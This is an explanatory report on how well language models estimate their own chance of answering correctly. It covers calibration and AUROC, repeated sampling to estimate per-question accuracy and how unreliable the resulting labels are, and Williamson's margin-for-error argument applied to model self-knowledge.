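# Language model self-evaluation errors on questions of intermediate difficulty

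## What does it mean for a language model to misjudge whether it knows an answer?

Self-evaluation means having a language model estimate its own chance of being right. Models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so the wording of an answer gives readers little warning of an error. With a good estimate of the chance of error, a user could decide when to check an answer, and software could decide when to look something up or decline to answer. The estimates are often wrong, and researchers disagree about where. Some find the errors on questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, while others find that the estimates are too high on nearly all questions.

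Models answer some questions correctly only some of the time because they pick each word partly at random. Suppose someone asks a model "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993?" 30 times, starting afresh each time. Twenty of the answers are right (*Sunset Boulevard*) and ten name some other show. The fraction 20/30, or about 0.67, describes whether the model knows the answer better than a yes or no does. This fraction is the model's per-question accuracy, written p, which is the share of its sampled answers to one question that are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used the same counts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to explain how they turned a model's answers into training data.

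A single answer is a poor guide to p. In the example, judging by one answer would label the question "unknown" one time in three. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines p as the share of correct answers over infinitely many samples and estimates it from 100. The paper compares this estimate with the result of one sampled answer, using the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions. Among questions where the single answer was wrong, the estimated p ranged from 0 to 1.

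Per-question accuracy is also not quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it is right about three times in four. A model can also have knowledge that its accuracy doesn't reflect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three open models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to score each candidate answer. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. So p measures a model's output, and "know" here loosely means that p is close to 1.

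### Three kinds of self-estimate

A self-estimate, c, is a number from 0 to 1 giving a model's estimated probability that its answer is correct. The model may state this number, or researchers may extract it from the model. Three kinds of self-estimate are common in the literature.

P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, before answering, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. One could prompt for it with "Here is a question. Do not answer it yet. How likely are you to get it right, from 0% to 100%?" Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the term, instead trained an extra output on the model to give the estimate. Their largest model's P(IK) was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when they placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) should rise in this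 case because p, the model's actual probability of answering correctly, also depends on what is in its context.

P(True) is the model's estimate that a proposed answer is correct. A prompt might give the musical question, add "Someone has proposed the answer *Evita*", and ask whether the proposal is true or false. Researchers then read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "true". Gekhman and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. They asked Google's open model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model had a 76% chance of writing "BMW" and about a 1% chance of writing "Volvo". Its P(True) was 0.98 for both the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group".

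Stated confidence is a model's own estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. A typical prompt is: "Answer the question, then give the chance that your answer is right, as a percentage." *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the fact-question benchmark SimpleQA, used a similar prompt. The paper also asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as an implied confidence. Calculating this frequency doesn't require an answer key. It differs from p because a model can repeat one wrong answer 100 times.

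These labels overlap. P(IK) and P(True) differ in what the model estimates, while "stated confidence" describes how the model expresses the estimate, so a percentage that a model writes before answering is both a stated confidence and a P(IK). Authors also use the names differently. Yang and colleagues use "P(True)" for the model's estimate of whether it can answer a question, made without seeing a proposed answer. This report calls that P(IK).

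Before the model answers the musical question, the ideal estimate is 0.67. After it has written an answer, the ideal estimate is 0 if the answer is *Evita* and 1 if it is *Sunset Boulevard*. A model could be good at making one of these estimates and bad at the other.

### Scoring the estimates

A model is calibrated if, over many questions, its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If it gives 80% confidence on each of a thousand questions, about 800 of its answers should be right. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped into bins by confidence.

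AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher self-estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. It can be used in the same way to compare any two groups. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses it on wrong answers only, to test whether a model's confidence separates near misses from gaps in knowledge. A near miss is a wrong answer to a question the model gets right when it is made multiple choice. Confidence, measured by the probability of the words in the reply, scored only 0.49 to 0.66.

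The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's self-estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and sorting. The invented numbers below, for two models that each answer four questions, show why all three measures are necessary.

| | Outcome | Model A's self-estimate | Model B's self-estimate |
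| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | right | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | right | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Question 4 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model A and Model B have the same Brier score. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B is overconfident by 0.3 on average, yet it always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

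Something close to Model A appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals on 842 test questions, 28% of which the models had answered correctly. Stated confidence, after a calibration step, had the lowest expected calibration error of the three, at about 0.03, because it stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%. Its Brier score was 0.171, compared with about 0.202 for giving 28% on every question and 0.147 for the best of the three signals, which was based on behavioral consensus.

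A well-calibrated model can still misjudge individual questions, even when its confidence estimates vary. *Beyond calibration* (2022) explains why this is true of classifiers in general. A calibrated score equals the average true probability over all the cases that receive that score, and individual cases can lie far from the average. The resulting error is called grouping loss, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended its study to language models. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that might be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis. The two errors could cancel exactly, making the model perfectly calibrated overall.

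A model can be perfectly calibrated and still misjudge its chances on questions of intermediate difficulty, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Suppose that, out of ten questions, a model always answers three correctly (p = 1), never answers another three correctly (p = 0), and answers each of the remaining four correctly half the time (p = 0.5). It gives a self-estimate of 0.8 to the three it always gets right and to two of the p = 0.5 questions, and 0.2 to the other five. The expected share of correct answers is (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8 among the questions marked 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2 among those marked 0.2, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet its self-estimates are off by 0.3 on the four p = 0.5 questions, too high on two and too low on two, and by 0.2 on the other six.

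AUROC can also miss errors on questions of intermediate difficulty. To compute it for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if p was above 0.5 and unknown otherwise, so a question with p = 0.55 counts the same as one with p = 0.95. Seeing where errors fall requires comparing c with p question by question, as Yang and colleagues do with a version of the Brier score that replaces the single outcome with p.

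### Where the errors might fall

Among all questions with the same p, the average squared gap between c and p splits into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = bias² + spread

Bias is the average of c minus p in that group, and a positive bias means the model is overconfident. Spread is the variance of the self-estimates in the group. In the ten-question example, the coin-flip questions have a bias of zero and a spread of 0.09, so all of their error comes from spread. We can use bias and spread to state the rival views fairly exactly.

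The middle-band hypothesis is that a model's self-estimates are good when p, its accuracy on a given question, is near 0 or 1, and poor on intermediate questions, where p is well away from both. Bias, spread or both could cause the errors. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to separate questions it had answered correctly from questions it had not. The two groups were mixed together near the dividing line, and they called this "gray zone" the core bottleneck for training models to say "I don't know". This is suggestive evidence at best, because almost any classifier is least reliable near its own dividing line, and a question's distance from that line is not the model's accuracy on it.

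The general-overconfidence hypothesis holds that self-estimates are too high at every level of difficulty, so bias is positive whenever p is below 1. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most had an AUROC above 0.5. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports overconfidence in both right and wrong answers. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near 0 when the answer came from the user, but as high as 60% when it came from the model.

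Neither result settles the question, because neither shows how the errors vary with p. A model whose average success estimate is too high could still make good estimates on easy tasks and very poor ones on hard tasks. That leaves a third possibility, the hard-question hypothesis, which holds that bias is largest when p is near 0 and shrinks, or even turns negative, as p rises. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79% across eleven models. The models were overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

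The three hypotheses can all be partly true. A model could have a large bias on hard questions and a large spread on intermediate ones. Where its errors are concentrated would then depend on whether one measures bias or spread.

### Why the difference matters

If the errors sit in a middle band, it makes sense to find that band and concentrate effort there. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers per fact in each language and labeled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. One sampled answer was enough to flag an unknown fact, and the flag was right 91–97% of the time. Separating facts the models knew well from facts they knew weakly took four or more samples. Sampling every fact once, then resampling only those not flagged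 as unknown, cut compute by a factor of two to three for the models that reason before answering. The models did not know most of these facts, so the saving would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

General overconfidence needs a different repair, in which one correction is applied to all self-estimates. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes the usual procedure, post-hoc calibration. Researchers take questions with known answers, compare self-estimates with outcomes, and fit a curve that maps each raw estimate to a corrected one. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never slopes downward, while Platt scaling fits an S-shaped one. Calibration is enough to fix Model B in the table, because a curve that maps 0.9 to 1 and 0.7 to 0 makes its self-estimates perfect. It does not help Model A, because the model's four self-estimates are identical and any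 curve would map them all to the same value.

In Yang and colleagues' results, such a correction helped much more on one set of questions than on another. For the open model Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression cut the average squared gap between stated confidence and p from 0.467 to 0.027 on a verified version of SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions. Presumably the model was almost always wrong on these questions, so pulling every estimate toward zero was nearly enough. On the easier TriviaQA, the gap fell only from 0.246 to 0.166. The error left after fitting the best single curve depends on the question, so lowering all the estimates together cannot remove it.

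Even so, a general correction can help a lot when failure is costly. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing the results of earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more. Their AUROC barely improved, and most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts.

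The hard-question hypothesis could require either of these corrections. If self-estimates rise with p but too slowly, a single curve that stretches the scale will fix them. If a hard question and an easy one both get an estimate of 0.8, no single curve can separate them, and the correction needs separate evidence of how hard the question is for that model.

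## Which questions does a model answer correctly only some of the time, and how reliably can they be identified?

Most studies that use repeated sampling to estimate p, the model's accuracy on each question, then sort the questions into a few groups. This makes it easy to find questions that the model almost never gets right, but questions in the middle are harder to identify because one or two lucky answers can move them into another group.

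### Sorting questions by repeated sampling

Many current schemes go back to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, an old Google model, simple factual questions, using ten prompts per question. Each prompt contained four randomly chosen example questions with answers. With each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable next word, so the ten answers at that setting could differ only because the prompts did. They then sorted each question into one of four categories based on its 170 answers.

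| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | right at temperature 0 with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | right at temperature 0 with some of the prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right at temperature 0, right at least once at 0.5 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
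| Unknown | never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The two middle categories held 40% of the questions. This is a generous count of intermediate questions, because one right answer in 160 samples was enough to make a question WeaklyKnown.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still sorts facts by these rules, but other papers keep the category names and change the thresholds. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 32 answers per question and required 85% to be correct for Highly Known and 30% for Maybe Known. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, calls a problem medium if some but not all of a fixed number of attempts pass. That label depends heavily on the number of attempts. A problem with a 98% chance of passing each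 attempt passes all of 8 attempts 85% of the time, and then counts as easy, but it passes all of 64 attempts only 27% of the time.

Aijaz and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, on obscure Arabic and English facts. A separate language model wrote the questions from Arabic Wikipedia articles, and models with 8 to 120 billion parameters gave eight answers per fact at temperature 0.7. A fact counted as "known" to a model if at least six of the eight answers were right, "weak" if two to five were, and "unknown" otherwise. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

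The same fact can get different labels under different schemes. If a fact has p = 0.02 with every prompt, it is labelled unknown about 99% of the time with 8 answers and these cut-offs. Under the 2024 rules it would usually be labelled WeaklyKnown, because 160 samples include at least one right answer about 96% of the time.

### How often the labels change

If a model's answers to a question are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance of exactly k right answers in 8 is

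P(k) = C(8, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(8 − k),

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 8. Adding up these chances gives the probability of each label under the 75% and 25% cut-offs.

| True p | Labeled unknown | Labeled weak | Labeled known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 32% | 68% |
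| 0.95 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The labels are least reliable at the cut-offs. A question with p = 0.75 just meets the definition of known but is labelled known only 68% of the time. At p = 0.5, the number of correct answers varies more from one draw to the next, but the question is far enough from both cut-offs that it is labelled weak 82% of the time.

Aijaz and colleagues checked their labels by drawing eight new answers for each of 5,004 facts from Google's open model Gemma-4-12B. The second draw confirmed 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones, but only 59.6% of the weak ones. Outright reversals were very rare, with one unknown fact in 1,814 becoming known.

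Eight answers can't give a much higher figure for weak facts. Even at the most favorable value of p, about 0.43, a second draw repeats the label weak only 85% of the time. If the true values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second draw would repeat about 65% of weak labels. Most of the instability is therefore probably sampling noise, and it doesn't show that the model's knowledge of these facts changed between draws.

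They also tested how many answers are needed by recomputing each label from one, two or four of its eight answers. For unknown facts, one answer gave the same label as all eight at least 98.9% of the time in every model. For the other facts, one answer did so only 57–79% of the time, two answers 75–87% and four answers 88–94%. One answer is bound to do badly on these facts because it is either right or wrong, so it can never produce the label "weak". The figures for two and four answers are somewhat inflated because the smaller sets came from the same eight answers that defined the label. Four answers are enough to predict roughly what eight would show, but the retest suggests that even eight are too few to label a weak fact reliably.

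The success of flagging a fact as unknown after one wrong answer also depends heavily on which facts were chosen. The method is right 91–97% of the time, but calling every fact unknown would be right 71–88% of the time. On a set of questions with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 44% of wrong answers would come from questions with p below 0.25. In an ordinary mix of questions, one answer therefore can't reliably separate the questions a model rarely answers correctly from the intermediate ones.

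Taking more samples helps, though slowly, and least at the cut-offs. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the measured share of right answers in T tries misses the true p by ε or more:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 · exp(−2Tε²).

By this bound, 185 tries are enough to estimate p to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 are enough for 0.02. The bound is conservative, but the number of tries needed does grow with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. A question whose p lies exactly on a cut-off stays ambiguous however many tries it gets. The paper used only 20 tries per question.

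*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that a published method for identifying problems a model almost never solves also gave inconsistent results. The method combined five sampling runs. Many problems counted as hard in only some of the runs, and most of the disagreement was near the cut-off of p = 0.1. Requiring zero right answers in 128 tries gave 181 hard problems, while another way of combining the same runs gave 228.

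With n samples per question, a success rate p below 1/n will probably look like zero, as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out. Its experiments used at least 16,384 samples per problem to measure very small success rates.

A researcher can avoid the cut-offs by using the estimate of p directly instead of labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did when they trained P(IK), but the estimate is still noisy. In the musical example, 20 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true p anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.81, so those 30 samples can't rule out a model's self-estimate of 0.8.

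Sampling more answers doesn't fix grading errors. If a model alternates between two correct spellings and the grader accepts only one, a question the model always answers correctly (p = 1) will look intermediate. Aijaz and colleagues matched answers against a list of accepted names and estimated that this misgraded 5–13% of answers in the four models they checked, mostly by rejecting correct ones. In a pilot with 200 facts, adding alternative names to the list raised the number of English facts counted as known from 6 to 30.

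### Why a model is right only some of the time

Two questions can have the same p for different reasons. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", and sometimes "Belmopan", the capital of the whole country. Here the correct answer has one strong alternative. When asked about Scott McGrew, a journalist, the model answered "film director", "actor" and "musician" before "journalist". This looks more like a weakly stored fact, where the model has learned that he is some sort of public figure and guesses his occupation.

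The distribution of wrong answers matters when agreement among answers is used as a sign of confidence. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time, so counting right answers gives p = 0.4 for both. On the first question, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, so its most common answer is wrong. On the second, it gives twelve different wrong answers 5% of the time each, so its most common answer is right by a wide margin.

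Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, included part of this distinction in a scheme that sorts questions into six categories based on seven answers to each. The scheme splits the questions a model never gets right by how much the wrong answers agree. If a model asked to name the largest planet answers "Saturn" every time, the question is a "confident unknown". If its answers vary among Mars, Venus and Earth, the question is an "unconfident unknown". They found that more accurate models gave more consistent answers, including consistently wrong ones. If that holds for newer models, they may have fewer intermediate questions and more that they reliably get wrong.

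Newer models seem to store most well-documented facts but fail to retrieve some of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers to each question. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

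These failures show why p can be intermediate when a study averages over several ways of asking. Not all of them are intermediate questions, since a model could have p = 1 in one direction and p = 0 in the other. At temperature 0, PaLM 2-S had only one possible answer per prompt, so for every MaybeKnown question, the choice of examples in the prompt determined whether the answer was right.

Rewording the question can have the same effect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered confidently but wrongly, and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases that added no information. They call the error a semantic illusion if any variation in wording, instructions or sampling settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. Even for the median semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the paraphrases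 correctly, and a Llama model 13%. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the label reflects the model's best result, whereas p measures its average.

On problems that take many steps, p can be intermediate even if no single step is difficult. If a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake, then p = 0.97^20, or about 0.54. Models that go back and check their work will do better. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models often build on an early error instead, in which case one early mistake is enough to make the answer wrong.

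Guessing can also give an intermediate p, as in Owain Evans's composite-number example from Kadavath and colleagues. There are 74 composite integers from 1 to 100, so a model that picks an integer in that range at random has p = 0.74 even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. Under the rules of Aijaz and colleagues, a question answered with eight such guesses would be labeled "known" about 65% of the time. A self-estimate of 0.74 would still correctly forecast the model's success rate, and p can only be used to check that forecast.

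Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, since random guessing among four options gives p = 0.25. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that models sometimes reach the right option through flawed reasoning, which makes such questions look easier than they are. Models also favor some options over others when they guess. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a model saw only the answer options for legal exam questions, in eight different orders, and had to pick the right one each time. It missed 29% of the questions all eight times and got 12% right all eight times, whereas random guessing would give about 10% and almost none. Something in the wording of the options led the model to the right answer on many questions and to a wrong one on many others. Subtracting a flat 25% for luck would therefore be a poor correction for any particular question.

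### Difficulty for whom, and at what settings

A question's difficulty for people is weak evidence of how often a model will answer it correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared more than 20 models with real students on medical, English and SAT exams. They asked the models to rate how hard each question would be for students, and also measured difficulty from the models' own answers. The ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results (1 would be perfect agreement). The difficulty measured from the models' answers matched the students' results even less well, and many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. A benchmark's "medium" label based on human results is therefore a poor way to find questions of intermediate difficulty for a model.

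Another model is a better guide, but mainly to what neither model knows. Aijaz and colleagues compared pairs of models from different families and found that, of the facts at least one model didn't know, 75–91% were unknown to both. Of the facts at least one model knew, only 16–61% were known to both. Much of the overlap in unknown facts is automatic, because most of these facts are unknown to every model. That overlap was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, compared with 5 to 12 times for known facts. Knowing that one model knows a fact is thus quite informative about another model, but far from decisive. Label noise can't explain the lower overlap on known facts, since two draws from the same model overlapped by 87% on them.

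Even closely matched models get different questions right. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. On the TriviaQA test set, the first model got 650 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 826 right that the first got wrong. A study of self-evaluation therefore has to measure p on the same model that gives the self-estimates.

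It also has to use the same settings. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, letting Gemma-4-12B reason before answering raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Earlier conversation can matter far more. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took facts that Llama 3.2 3B had answered correctly and pressed the model until it accepted a false answer. They then asked for the answer again, telling the model to disregard earlier claims. With the whole argument still in its context, the model was right in 16 of 46 cases. When they replaced the argument with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it was right in 42 of 46. Similar comparisons with Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so an effect this large may be specific to one small model.

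Temperature has the most systematic effect. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured it on four open models with programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer every time, apart from randomness from outside sources such as the hardware, so p is either 0 or 1 and no question is intermediate. As the temperature rises, nearly every question follows one of two curves. If the answer at temperature 0 is right, p starts at 1 and falls. If it is wrong, p starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls as the output degrades into noise. Some of the questions a model gets wrong at temperature 0 are easy, and it gets them mostly right with a very small amount of randomness.

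Suppose, as a simplified case, that an answer is a single word and that at temperature 1 the model gives the right word a probability of 0.4 and one wrong word 0.6. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of the right word is then 0.40 at temperature 1 (used by Kadavath and colleagues), 0.36 at 0.7 (Aijaz and colleagues), 0.31 at 0.5 (the 2024 study), and 0 at temperature 0. A model asked how likely it is to answer correctly isn't normally told the temperature, so even one that knew its own probabilities perfectly would have to guess which of these numbers to give.

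## Why would self-knowledge be expected to fail near a boundary?

Questions of intermediate difficulty lie near the boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) gives a general argument that people can't always tell which side of such a boundary they are on, even when it concerns their own feelings. He develops the argument in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

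### A slowly warming morning

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, meaning that they will know it if they do what they can to find out. Feeling cold seems luminous, because it is hard to see how someone could feel cold, think carefully about whether they do, and still not know.

Suppose a woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she thinks carefully about whether she feels cold. Her answer starts as a firm yes, becomes hesitant, turns into "It's hard to say", and ends as a firm no. If dawn is at six, the morning lasts 21.6 million milliseconds, and she notices no change in her feelings from one millisecond to the next. Now consider four statements:

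1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. If she feels cold at any moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
3. If she knows at any moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon she does not feel cold.

These statements can't all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by statement 2 she knows it, and by statement 3 she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step 21.6 million times implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts statement 4. Statements 1 and 4 are part of the story, so either 2 or 3 must be false. Williamson rejects statement 2, which luminosity implies for someone paying full attention.

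He keeps statement 3, the margin-for-error premise, because he thinks knowledge requires reliability. A millisecond later, the woman is almost as confident that she feels cold, on almost the same basis. If she no longer felt cold by then, that later confidence would be misplaced, and her earlier confidence would have been too close to an error to count as knowledge.

It follows that at some moment she feels cold and can't know it. If her last cold moment is millisecond 10,000,000, she doesn't know at that moment that she feels cold, because a millisecond later she no longer feels cold. The argument guarantees only this one millisecond of ignorance, but her ignorance could last much longer, depending on how finely she can tell her feelings apart.

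Williamson gives a simpler example of this margin. Someone looks at a tree and believes that it is at most 50 feet high. She could easily have believed the same if the tree had been an inch taller. If it is exactly 50 feet high, her belief is true, but it came too close to being false to count as knowledge.

The chain of tiny steps resembles an old puzzle about baldness, in which one extra hair never seems to turn a bald man into one who isn't bald, yet enough extra hairs do. Critics might suspect that Williamson's argument also depends on a vague word. He answers that making the words precise solves the baldness puzzle but doesn't weaken his argument. If "bald" means having fewer than 10,000 hairs, the 10,000th hair makes the difference. If "feels cold" means being below an exact physiological value that the woman can't measure, the margin-for-error premise is as plausible as before, because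 it depends on her limited ability to distinguish similar feelings.

The argument extends to nearly any condition that people can enter or leave gradually, including knowledge. Williamson concludes that, for most facts, people can know the fact without being in a position to know that they do. They can also fail to know it without being in a position to know that they don't. This version of the argument is the closest to the case of asking a model whether it knows an answer.

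### Can belief keep exact pace with feeling?

Most critics attack the margin-for-error premise. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained* (2008), grants that knowledge plausibly requires a person to avoid false beliefs in very similar situations, but this requirement alone does not establish the premise. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. She would then have no false belief a millisecond later, so nothing would count against her knowledge a millisecond earlier.

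Berker thinks that defenders of luminosity will readily accept this possibility. Many of them hold that feeling cold and believing, after careful reflection, that one feels cold are constitutively linked: the connection is part of what it is to feel cold. If so, the feeling and the belief can't vary independently in the way Williamson's argument requires, and he has assumed what his opponents deny.

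In reply, *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) bases the premise on an empirical claim about people. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes it holds a lot is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. Beliefs about feelings presumably behave the same way. Even if the woman's belief ended exactly when the feeling did, she could easily have gone on believing for a moment longer, and that possibility makes her belief unreliable just before the boundary.

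This first reply doesn't work if feeling and belief are constitutively linked, because she then couldn't have gone on believing. For that case Srinivasan turns to degrees of confidence. In one example, Henrietta watches a full glass drain and judges whether it is at least half empty. She counts as believing it is once her confidence reaches 80%, which happens exactly when the glass becomes half empty, so her beliefs about the glass are always true. But just before that moment she is 79% confident of something false, and she would sometimes act on it. Srinivasan argues that this undermines Henrietta's claim to know that the glass is half empty when it has only just become so.

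Berker finds this standard too strict. He imagines a person whose confidence falls in step with her feeling of cold and drops below the level needed for belief exactly when the feeling ends. In his view, no one could be more reliable than that. Srinivasan disagrees and offers the counterexample of Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, Henry is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it isn't.

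A person would escape the argument only if their confidence jumped at the boundary. If Henrietta's confidence leapt from 0 to 80% just as the glass became half empty, the condition would be luminous for her. Srinivasan accepts that such a creature is possible but thinks that people aren't like that. She also allows that philosophers can still resist the argument if they treat self-knowledge as a special case that doesn't require reliability.

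### A noisy signal and a threshold

Even if Williamson is right, his conclusion is about missing knowledge, not error. Merlo points out in *Privileged access without luminosity* that the woman can suspend judgment when the question becomes hard, and then she need not have any false beliefs about her feelings. We can predict mistakes only if we assume that she must answer yes or no.

According to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, the reliability of a perceptual judgment depends on how strong the internal response is relative to random noise. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales proposes that introspective judgments work in a similar way.

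A simple version for language models assumes that a model has an internal signal equal to p, its accuracy on the question, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The model reports "I know" when the signal is above a threshold t. Then

chance of reporting "I know" = Φ((p − t)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that a model counts as knowing an answer if p is above 0.5, and that σ is 0.15, a value chosen only for illustration. The table gives the chance of a wrong report for a model whose threshold is in the right place and for one whose threshold is too low.

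| p | Correct report | Wrong reports with t = 0.5 | Wrong reports with t = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | "I don't know" | under 1% | 25% |
| 0.4 | "I don't know" | 25% | 91% |
| 0.6 | "I know" | 25% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | "I know" | under 1% | under 1% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the model makes nearly all its mistakes near the boundary, equally in both directions, as the middle-band hypothesis predicts. The model with the lower threshold is overconfident, since almost all its mistakes are false claims to know. Its error rate is still highest on intermediate questions, but only on those below the boundary.

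Hard questions can produce most of the errors even when the error rate is higher on intermediate ones. If the overconfident model faces 900 questions with p = 0.1 and 100 with p = 0.4, it will wrongly claim to know the answers to about 227 of the hard questions and 91 of the intermediate ones. Hard questions could therefore produce most of the false claims on a set of obscure facts, most of which a model almost never gets right.

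### From feeling cold to "I know this answer"

Williamson was writing about people, so applying his argument to language models is an inference. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) also applies the theory of knowledge to AI self-assessment, but it addresses a different question, whether an AI agent should drop a conclusion whenever it reviews that conclusion and judges it unjustified.

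Berker's objection is much weaker for language models than for people. A model's self-estimate is a separate output from its answers, and an estimate of "I know" doesn't make those answers correct. The estimate can differ greatly from the model's actual accuracy, as in the Volvo bus example.

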